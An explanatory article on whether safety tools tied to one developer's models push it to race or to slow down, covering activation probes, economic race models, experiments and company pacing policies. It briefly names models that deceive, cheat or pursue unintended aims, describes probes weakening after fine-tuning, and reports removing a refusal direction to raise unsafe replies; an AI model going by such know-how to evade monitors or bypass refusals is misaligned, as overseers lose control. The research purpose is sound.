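# When safety tools tied to one developer's models create incentives to race

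## What ties a safety tool to one developer

Companies that develop AI models also develop safety tools, which are methods for understanding, monitoring, testing or restraining a model so that it does less harm. Some of these tools can be used only on the models of the developer that built them. A tool is tied to its developer in this way if it works on no other model, if only the developer has the access it needs, or if the developer hasn't published it. Owning a tied tool might make a developer more or less inclined to release its models before its rivals do. There is little direct evidence that a tied tool has ever changed a release date, so the debate relies mostly on economic models and argument.

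*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained to catch people asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of an input from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing that input. Probes are cheap to run because Gemini produces its activations anyway and the probe adds only a little arithmetic, while having a second language model read every conversation might double the cost. The team's chosen probe had a weighted error rate of 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google now uses probes informed by this work in Gemini products.

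Suppose that a rival is about to release a model that is just as useful to an attacker. Google's probe cannot read it, and the simplest kind of probe shows why. Its score for a prompt is

(1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the list of activations for the j-th of the prompt's n tokens (words or pieces of words) and w is a list of weights, one per activation, learned from labelled examples. A score above some threshold raises an alarm. If the rival's model has longer or shorter lists, the multiplication has no meaning. Among the open models that Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used for some of their tests, the length runs from 2,048 to 4,096. Equal length would not rescue the probe either, since the 500th number in one model has no reason to mean what the 500th number means in another.

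### Four kinds of safety tool

A probe is one tool among many, and they differ in how much of the model their user has to see.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computation. One well-known product is the refusal direction. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computes one by taking a model's average activations over 128 harmful instructions and subtracting its average over 128 harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. Removing it raised the share of unsafe replies to harmful prompts from under a tenth to about half. Such work needs access to the model's internals, known as white-box access, and here the researcher must be able to change the activations as well as read them.

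Monitoring means watching a model while people use it. Google's probe does this with white-box access. A text filter such as Llama Guard, which flags unsafe prompts and replies, does a similar job with black-box access, meaning access only to inputs and outputs. Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that developers can more easily reuse a text filter across models, but that the filter has no access to what happens inside a model before the reply appears.

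Evaluators test a model to find out what it can or will do, preferably before release. For example, they might give the model a hacking exercise and record whether it succeeds. Black-box access is enough to run the exercise, but perhaps not to trust a reassuring result. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who can examine activations or retrain the model will find dangerous capabilities that questioning alone misses.

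Control means restraints that should hold even if a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. For example, a developer might let a model write code but require a person, or an older and more trusted model, to approve the code before it runs. Whoever imposes this rule doesn't need to look inside the model, but must be able to set which files it can access and which actions need approval. A rival could adopt the same rule for its own model without using any numbers from the first developer.

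### Three ties and their remedies

The technical tie comes from fitting a tool to one model's activations. Bakker and Louizos point out that a developer building a probe for a new model may have to collect labelled activations, choose a layer of the network to read, and then fit and validate the probe again. This ties the tool to a model rather than a company, so it can cause problems for the tool's owner too. Duan trained probes on two open models, froze them, and then made routine post-release changes to the models. Compressing a model by using less precise numbers rarely did damage. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) cut a probe's score by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Google would have to do the same work for its next Gemini that a rival has to do today, although it would already have the data and experience.

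Rebuilding a tool or translating it for another model can remedy a technical tie. Bakker and Louizos translate with anchors, a fixed set of a few hundred example texts that every model processes. They describe each new input by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. The list of angles has the same length and order for every model, so a probe trained on one model's angles can run on another's. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead describes small adapters that convert each model's activations into a common format. Armstrong and colleagues use unlabeled prompts to fit a map directly from one model's activations to another's. A tool can keep much of its effect after such a move, though not reliably for every task and model.

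An access tie exists when only the developer can see the model's internals. As of January 2026, outside evaluators often had black-box access and days rather than weeks to work, according to Charnock and colleagues. Developers limit access because even the probabilities that a model assigns to its next word can reveal its size and design, an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how between them, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Better probes would not remove these concerns. The remedies are institutional or contractual, with some engineering. They include an interface that runs agreed analyses without handing over the model's parameters, document rooms on the developer's premises, and non-disclosure agreements. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also includes clean teams, people who see confidential information but take no part in their employer's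 competitive decisions. Most of these proposals are meant for independent evaluators. Developers would presumably be more reluctant to give a competitor the same access.

A safety tool can be tied to one developer because the methods behind it are unpublished. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) warned early on that if alignment, the work of making models act as people intend, becomes part of a company's competitive advantage, AI as a whole could end up less safe. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* draws on accounts from current and former staff to argue that leading developers keep some safety research internal. Its author is much less sure why. Lack of time to write up results may explain a good deal of it. A more speculative explanation is safety hoarding, which is withholding useful safety research for commercial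 gain. The obvious remedy is to publish the research. Where publication would help attackers, developers could share it through an intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up in 2023, or let auditors inspect it in confidence.

These ties often occur together, and removing only one may achieve little. Armstrong and colleagues' map needs activations from both models on the same prompts, so two rivals could not use it unless one of them, or a third party they both trusted, held both sets. Anchors require less sharing, because the owner could give the rival the anchor texts and the finished probe to run privately on its own model, but the owner would still have to be willing to do so.

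Google's probe has a technical tie and an access tie but little secrecy. Kramár and colleagues published their designs as a case study for other developers who want to deploy probes. A rival cannot use Google's probe, but it can read the paper, collect its own labelled attacks and harmless look-alikes, and train its own probe. For a rival with the staff and the will to do this, the technical tie only adds work and delay. Secrecy is worse because a rival may not know that there is anything to build.

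### Race, lead time and the safety tax

Whether that delay matters depends on what the developers are competing for. A race here means competition in which the reward for being first leads developers to accept more risk than they otherwise would. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) applies the idea to firms, laboratories and states.

Fudenberg and Koh give a simplified version with two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). At every moment, each firm picks a speed of development between zero (a pause) and one (the maximum). A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than the maximum speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike that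 permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger per unit of time stays the same or grows as that firm gets further above the threshold. Racing means developing at full speed whatever happens, while pacing means holding capability back so that safety can catch up.

In this model, the leader's advantage is a gap in capability. It can also be measured as lead time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current capability. If the gap is G and the leader pauses, a follower at full speed catches up in G units of time, so that is the longest the leader can pause without losing first place. Both firms have the same safety threshold, so the model can't represent a tied tool, which would in effect raise the threshold for only one of them.

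The safety tax is the extra cost, or lost performance, of deploying a safer system instead of a less safe equivalent. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, take the idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and put it into a formula. A developer divides its computing power between performance and safety, and the safety it achieves is

s = A · Xˢᵅ · p⁻ᶿ

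where Xˢ is the computing power spent on safety, α is how well that spending pays off, p is the system's performance, and A is the developer's productivity at making systems safe. The exponent θ carries the tax. Raising performance by 1% lowers safety by about θ%, so a large θ means that a developer pays heavily in performance for a safe system. In this notation a tied tool that works would raise A for its owner alone. The owner would get more safety from the same computing power, or the same safety while spending more on performance. Nothing in the formula settles which of the two it would choose.

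### The claim in four steps

The worry about tied tools can now be put as a chain:

1. The tool does not transfer to rivals' models.
2. Its owner believes that the tool lowers the risk from its own model.
3. The owner expects rivals to deploy without the tool or anything as good.
4. Therefore the owner gains by deploying sooner.

Experiments can test step 1 by running the tool on another developer's model and measuring how much of its effect remains. Step 2 is a belief that can be wrong. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as narratives, so a developer could have a good probe and still overestimate how well it protects. Step 3 is a forecast about competitors. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes the fear behind it, that holding back will let competitors gain the benefits of deploying first. The step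 fails if rivals have built an equivalent tool, perhaps in secret, or if they would have waited.

Step 4 does not follow from the other three without an account of what deploying sooner achieves. Jensen and colleagues consider two possibilities. In one, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. In the other, every competitor can. In an invented example, the owner's system is safe with probability 0.9 and the rival's with probability 0.5. If only the winner matters and each has an even chance of winning, the overall chance of safety is 0.70. It rises to 0.82 if the owner hurries and lifts its chance of winning to 80%. If both can cause a disaster, the chance of safety is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 whoever wins. The owner would still win more often by hurrying, so it would keep its commercial reason to do so, but it could no longer claim that hurrying protects anyone else. Both calculations also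 assume that hurrying doesn't make the owner's system less safe, which a positive θ makes doubtful.

There are three views of how private safety tools affect a race between developers. The first is that they speed their owner up, because they make an early release look safe to the people deciding on it. The second is that they let their owner go slower, much as a developer in Jensen and colleagues' model can both win and be safe if it pays sufficiently less for computing power than its rivals. The third is that sharing safety tools would ease the race. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay about competition between states, proposes publishing alignment methods while keeping capabilities private, on the grounds that this gives up almost no lead time and lowers everyone's risk.

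## The case that a private safety tool pushes its owner to deploy first

A developer with a finished model can release it now or make it safer first, but a rival might release one in the meantime. People who expect private safety tools to speed up their owners think the tool makes waiting less useful or coming second worse. The tool could lower the owner's risk, encourage it to release before a less safe rival does, encourage it to use the tool before a new architecture makes the tool useless, or give it a chance to make its own architecture the standard. Economists have modelled the reasoning behind the first two effects, though not with a safety tool tied to one developer's models. The other two are mostly conjecture.

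### Four channels

A developer whose model helps an attacker may face lawsuits and lose customers, and a large enough disaster would also harm its own staff. A probe that catches half of the dangerous requests makes an early release less risky for the developer. It also leaves less for further safety work to fix, so the developer gains less by delaying. This incentive would exist even if the owner were completely selfish and every rival were careful.

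A developer with a tied safety tool might deploy first to pre-empt a rival's model. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, sums up the usual answer to students who ask why anyone is still building dangerous AI: "if we don't build it, then they will". The developer can add that its rivals will build it without the tool. If a disaster at a rival would harm the developer too, deploying first protects both the developer and the public, but only if it stops the rival's release or makes that release less dangerous.

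A tied tool may also stop working when models move to a new architecture, which is the design of a model's computation, as distinct from its size or training data. Most current language models share an architecture called the transformer. A developer that can monitor its transformers well, but expects the industry to replace them, might want to deploy the strongest model it can while its tools still work. No one seems to have published a model of this incentive. The nearest evidence is Duan's finding that fine-tuning often weakens probes, since a new architecture would change far more than fine-tuning does. The developer could also protect its investment in the tools by keeping the old architecture for longer, which might slow the developer down.

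In the standard-setting channel, the owner hopes that customers, auditors and regulators will build around its architecture. A safety tool that works only on that architecture would then become a selling point, and rivals would have to adopt the architecture or do without the tool. Releasing early helps if early customers stay, and *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why they might. Users' prompts and corrections help the early firm improve its model, which attracts more users. An AI agent that has learned someone's habits is also inconvenient to replace. These arguments apply to products in general, and nobody appears to have shown that a safety tool has ever given a developer this kind of advantage.

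### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, only to show how the channels fit together. An owner and a rival compete to deploy first, and the first deployment ends the race. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a disaster does 200 in harm to each of them, whoever causes it. If the owner deploys now, the risk of disaster is 0.30. If it waits and then deploys, the risk is 0.10. The rival deploys during the wait with probability q, also with a 0.30 risk of disaster.

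Without any tool, the owner faces three possible payoffs:

- Deploy now: 0.70 × 100 − 0.30 × 200 = 70 − 60 = 10
- Wait, then deploy: 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 200 = 90 − 20 = 70
- Wait, and the rival deploys: 0.70 × 20 − 0.30 × 200 = 14 − 60 = −46

Waiting leads to 70 with probability 1 − q and to −46 with probability q, so on average it pays

70(1 − q) − 46q = 70 − 116q

The owner should deploy now only if 10 > 70 − 116q, where q is the chance that its rival deploys first. That requires q to exceed 60/116, or about 52%, so an owner that puts the chance at one in three will wait.

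If the owner has a private tool that halves its own risk, both today and after the wait, deploying now carries a risk of 0.15 and has an expected value of 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 200 = 55. Deploying later carries a risk of 0.05 and has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85 if the rival doesn't win first. The rival doesn't have the tool, so the owner still gets −46 if the rival wins. The expected value of waiting is therefore 85(1 − q) − 46q = 85 − 131q, and the owner deploys now if q exceeds 30/131, or 23%. The same one in three chance is above this threshold, so the owner no longer waits.

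If the tool will not work on the later model, deploying now still yields 55, but deploying later yields only 70, as it did without a tool. Waiting therefore yields 70 − 116q again, and the threshold falls to 15/116, or about 13%.

| | No tool | Tool works now and later | Tool works only now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's risk now | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Owner's risk after waiting | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
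| Payoff from deploying now | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Payoff from waiting | 70 − 116q | 85 − 131q | 70 − 116q |
| Deploys now if q exceeds | 52% | 23% | 13% |

The threshold falls because halving a large risk raises the payoff more than halving a small one. The tool adds 45 to the payoff from deploying now and only 15 to the payoff from deploying later. A tool that instead cut both risks by five percentage points would add 15 to each, and the threshold would fall only to 46%. So the result depends on the tool reducing risk more for the current model than for the later, safer one. That seems plausible for a monitor that catches a fixed share of attacks, but less obvious for a tool that helps researchers find and repair faults, because that work may take months to reduce risk.

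Standard-setting adds little in this example. If the winner's standard shut out the loser, leaving it with nothing instead of 20, the threshold for an owner whose tool keeps working would move from 23% to 21%, because the owner mainly fears that the rival will cause a disaster. Standard-setting would matter more in a market where disasters were unlikely and the winner took nearly all the profit.

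### What the published models add

None of the published models described here includes a safety tool that only one developer owns. But they show when fear of a rival leads to recklessness, and it is fairly easy to see where such a tool would fit into them.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI turns out well with probability s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

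Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety s, the second team must drop its own safety to just below s − Δ. That would give it a payoff of about s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if the lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity e. Any more caution would tempt the second team to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the winner's AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. More teams raise the risk because the top two are usually closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), which halves when the number of teams n goes from two to five.

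In this model, a given level of safety slows every team by the same amount. A small extension, which is not in the paper, gives one team a tool that adds 0.1 to its chance of a good outcome without slowing it down. If the second team owns the tool, overtaking becomes more attractive, and the leader has to cut its safety level from 0.5 to 0.33 to stay in front. The owner still loses, but its tool has made its rival take more risk. If the leader owns the tool, its AI is more likely to turn out well, so the second team minds losing less and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.57. The model therefore gives the view some support, but only when the owner is behind.

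*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post based largely on joint work with Nuño Sempere, objects that results like these depend on a cliff. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a tiny increase in speed can turn certain defeat into certain victory, so it is worth paying for with a tiny loss of safety. If extra speed only raises the chance of winning gradually, a developer should move resources from safety to speed only when

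(percentage fall in its chance of building safe AI) / (percentage rise in its chance of winning) < 1 − αβ

Here α is the value to the developer of the rival's success, as a fraction of the value of the developer's own success, and β is the rival's chance of building safe AI divided by the developer's. If the rival is so careful that αβ exceeds 1, the right-hand side is negative and cutting corners to win never benefits the developer.

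The post does not discuss tied tools, but the formula gives the clearest support for the view that they speed up their owners. Suppose that α is 0.8 and that both developers are equally safe, so β is 1. A developer will then accept at most a 0.2% fall in safety for each 1% rise in its chance of winning. If a private tool doubles that developer's chance of building safe AI, however the developer divides its resources, β falls to 0.5. The developer will then accept a fall of up to 0.6%, because it is now safer and so thinks it more important to win.

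This argument has limits even against a reckless rival. In one of the post's cases, as a developer moves towards its rival's allocation of resources, its chance of winning rises steadily to one half and its safety falls steadily to the rival's level. If the developer cares only that someone builds safe AI, it should make this move only if its chance of winning starts below a quarter. (The post originally gave a different condition, which its author corrected in the comments.) A frontrunner with a good safety tool therefore could not use this argument to justify hurrying.

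*Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) comes closest to modelling the pre-emption channel. In its model, two states each have a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most capable version of the technology that its knowledge allows, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At levels 1 and 2, a more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. At level 3, the state has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.

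A leader at level 2 has a good reason to wait for level 3, but a laggard at level 1 may force its hand. The laggard will gamble if it hates losing enough and its cruder technology has a decent chance of winning. Because the leader would share in any resulting disaster, it sometimes deploys a riskier version itself to end the race first. Stafford and colleagues also examine the case where a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it. Both states still take risks to win, but neither has any reason to pre-empt the other's recklessness.

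This matters for AI companies because they could cause both kinds of disaster. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice mostly hurts its developer and the developer's customers, so a rival has no safety reason to deploy first. A model that helps someone release a pathogen endangers every developer. The pre-emption channel requires the second kind of harm. It also requires an owner that is safer than its rival for some reason other than being ahead. There is no such reason in the model of Stafford and colleagues, because safety there comes from general knowledge, which also makes a state more capable.

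Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even the prospect of a terrible disaster need not deter players from deploying first. In his model, the winner takes almost everything, both players suffer equally from a catastrophe, and the risk is the same whoever deploys. The harm from a catastrophe therefore reduces the payoffs from going first and going second by the same amount, so it cancels out when a player compares them.

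The worked example shows the same cancellation when nobody has a tool. The payoff is 10 from deploying now and −46 from letting the rival deploy, a difference of 56. If the loss from a disaster is 2,000 instead of 200, the payoffs are −530 and −586, and the difference is still 56. A private tool ends the cancellation because it makes the owner less likely than its rival to cause a disaster. The difference is then 101 when the loss is 200 and 371 when it is 2,000. A worse disaster therefore gives the owner more reason to beat the rival. It also gives the owner more reason to wait for a safer version, and that effect is stronger in this example, so the owner's threshold for deploying now rises from 23% to 36%.

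The number of competitors matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the danger rises. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects to be worse off on average if the AI is built. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

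A firm in this position could use a tied tool to improve its odds in a race that it cannot stop. The model does not include such a tool. Its closest substitute is a bigger budget, since a tool that lets a firm achieve the same safety with fewer resources also frees resources for other uses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that bigger budgets for every firm always bring the technology sooner. Whether they also make it more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number, and with few firms the extra money can make it safer. Their analysis does not cover the case where only one firm gets the extra resources.

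Choi and colleagues model when two firms choose to release a technology. Each can deploy in the first period or run private tests and decide in the second. A firm that deploys alone in the first period gets a larger share of the market. If the technology is very likely to be unsafe, both wait. At somewhat lower risk, there can be too little early deployment, because each firm hopes to learn from the other's experience. At still lower risk, both may deploy prematurely for fear of losing the market. This fits the idea that a developer is more willing to rush when it feels safer. However, premature release is also more likely when the two firms' risks are closely correlated, because a firm gains more from being early if its rival's product will also be safe and competitive. A tied tool would presumably make the firms' risks less correlated, which by itself would make premature release less likely.

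### Experiments with people and language models

In two recent studies, players competed in an artificial AI race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also gave a higher payoff in that round, whatever the other company did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

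The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A company that lost the race could not suffer a setback.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict what they did. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the most robust was that players responded to their rival's last move. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

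The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The finding is a reasonable basis for another experiment but too fragile to support much on its own.

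Another comparison in the same data bears more directly on tied tools, because lowering the maximum setback risk resembles giving players a safety tool, although here both players in a pair got it. From the second round on, people with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe 64% of the time, against 56% in each of the other two groups, as the lower-risk channel predicts. But the researchers added the 10% group later, and more than two thirds of its members were South African, compared with under a quarter of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

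In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the two-player game with seven language models in place of people (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time, and the human players chose it 56% of the time.

Falling behind had no consistent effect on the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described its company's executive as keen on risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal is an artefact, because players that often choose Unsafe are more likely to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85%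 of the time whatever its position, unless the prompt described its executive.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested one further model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and an expected payoff only 17%. Larger models may do better, but until someone tests them, their choices in the game are poor evidence about strategy and even poorer evidence about how a company would behave.

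Even the human experiment is weak evidence about companies. Its players risked a few pounds over about twenty minutes, while a company's release decision involves executives, engineers, lawyers and investors who may disagree with one another. Companies also have reputations to protect, answer to regulators and can talk to their competitors. A setback in the game hurt only the player who caused it, so nobody had a reason to pre-empt a dangerous rival. Nor did either player have a safety tool that the other lacked. A new experiment could cheaply add this difference by halving the setback risk of one player in each pair and telling both players. If the player with the lower risk then chose Unsafe more often, that would be direct evidence for the lower-risk channel, at least among people playing for small sums.

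### Where the argument breaks

The pre-emption argument fails if rivals are as safe as the owner, because the owner then protects nobody by deploying first. It may still hurry to make money. In the worked example, the owner's threshold for hurrying rises from 23% to 31% if a rival has an equally good tool, which is still well below the 52% threshold if neither has one.

Something similar happens if being first brings little advantage. One reader of *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* comments that several developers will probably share the market, and that a company can capture a lot of value without being first. If losing were worth 100 in the worked example, the same as winning, the owner would have no commercial reason to hurry. Its threshold would still be only 40%, because it would want to keep a more dangerous rival from deploying. It would have no reason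 at all to hurry only if the rival were also equally safe. Deploying now would then give the owner 55, letting the rival deploy would also give it 55, and deploying later would give it 85, so it would lose nothing by waiting even if the rival were certain to go first.

Developers could make losing to a rival less bad by agreeing that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where it has the same effect as lower enmity. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the firms regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster and a rival's victory as 60% as bad. With a lead of 0.3, the winner's safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A tied tool would have less influence on release dates in an industry with such an agreement, because winning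 would matter less to its owner.

Doubt about the tool also weakens the argument. An owner that thinks its tool is equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing has a threshold of 36% rather than 23%. While waiting, it might also learn whether the tool works, which is another reason to be patient.

The most worrying case is an owner that is certain its tool works when the tool is useless. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of deploying first. The owner expects a payoff of 55 from deploying now and about 46 from waiting, so it deploys. Without the tool, it would have waited. Its true expected payoff is 10 from deploying and about 35 from waiting.

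## The case that a private safety tool lets its owner go slower

A private safety tool might also let its owner wait. A developer that leads its rivals in both capability and safety could give up part of its lead to be careful. If customers and staff prefer a safer developer, a better tool could also bring in business without an early release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the usual example for both arguments, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written about them at length.

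### Spending a lead

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that a lead between countries could also make time for safety work. He hoped interpretability would become something like a medical scan for AI that could reveal faults such as a tendency to deceive. He thought this was likely within five to ten years, but that extremely capable AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If export controls on chips kept the United States and other democracies a year or two ahead of China, the democracies could "spend" part of that lead on interpretability and still build the most powerful AI first. If both sides reached it at the same time, he thought slowing down would be essentially impossible.

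In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) proposes a similar plan for companies. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which some critics want AI companies to do. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but if nobody can arrange one, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as they stay ahead of the leading company that doesn't. They would start as late as they could, so that very advanced models could help with alignment research. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one.

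The plan assumes that researchers could use the extra time well. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they couldn't have done so in 2023, because models were too weak to show much of the deception and cheating that researchers need to study. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic has made a limited promise to slow down if it has a lead. The promise, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), applies to what the company calls a highly capable model, such as one that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a "significant lead", which it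 does not quantify.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic's policy before February 2026 started from strict safeguards, which the company could relax if competitors did not match them. Anthropic now starts from a lower level and adds stronger safeguards only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

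The worked example in the previous section shows why a rival's progress matters so much. The owner waits only if q, the chance that the rival deploys during the wait, is below a threshold. A tool that works both now and later lowers that threshold from 52% to 23%, which makes the owner less patient.

A tool that needs time to work has the opposite effect. Suppose an interpretability method does nothing for a model released today, but researchers can use it during the wait to find and repair faults, which halves the later risk from 0.10 to 0.05. Deploying now is then worth 10, as it was without a tool, and waiting is worth 85 − 131q. The owner waits if q is below 75/131, or 57%, which is only slightly higher than the threshold without a tool. Even a method that removed all the risk by the end of the wait would raise the threshold only to 62%.

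A lead makes more difference, because it lowers q. Suppose that the safety work takes six months. The rival can't deploy until it has caught up, and is then equally likely to deploy at any time in the next six months. If the owner's lead is L months, the chance that the rival deploys during the wait is

q = (6 − L)/6

A lead of three months makes this 50%. The owner needs the following leads before a six-month wait is worthwhile:

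| | Waits if q is below | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 52% | 2.9 months |
| Tool works now and later | 23% | 4.6 months |
| Tool works only now | 13% | 5.2 months |
| Tool works only after the wait | 57% | 2.6 months |

With a lead of one month, none of these owners would wait six months, but any of them could wait one month without the rival deploying first. Even with a short lead, then, waiting is worthwhile as long as a month of work makes the model safer.

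Real leads may be about that short. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause to use its lead for alignment research, before building far more powerful AI in the hope of one decisive act that makes the world safe. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month when it is time to pause, but grants that the plan is one of the few complete ones anyone has for a very hard problem.

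Alexander's version partly answers the objection about the size of the lead. If Anthropic's closest rival joined the pause, the two companies could wait until a third caught up, which might take longer. But the extra time would come from an agreement between rivals, and a private tool would do little to bring one about.

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company can still release the model during that time. Amodei would also like the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, but he has not offered to wait that long alone.

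In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond Anthropic's control, so six waits would add up to 84 days. In his view, a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Yet if CA23 is right about the lead, each wait would take up about half of that lead or more. The wait could therefore be a real sacrifice for Anthropic and still be far too short to solve alignment.

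### The race to the top

Amodei calls his other argument the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes how it should work. A company develops a safety technique and publishes it so that other companies can adopt it. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to match those practices. The company also publishes detailed analyses of the risks, which help the public oversee the whole industry.

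Amodei's most concrete example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that it could mislead rivals. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may name a practice they think the company wants to hear about. A rival would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good.

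In the November essay, Amodei also rejects the common reading of "the race to the top" as a hurry to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. That reading would be the pre-emption argument from the previous section. Amodei instead wants to make rivals less dangerous, which would leave less reason to pre-empt them. CA23 describes Anthropic as racing anyway. Both accounts could be accurate, since Amodei is defining a slogan and CA23 is interpreting what the company does.

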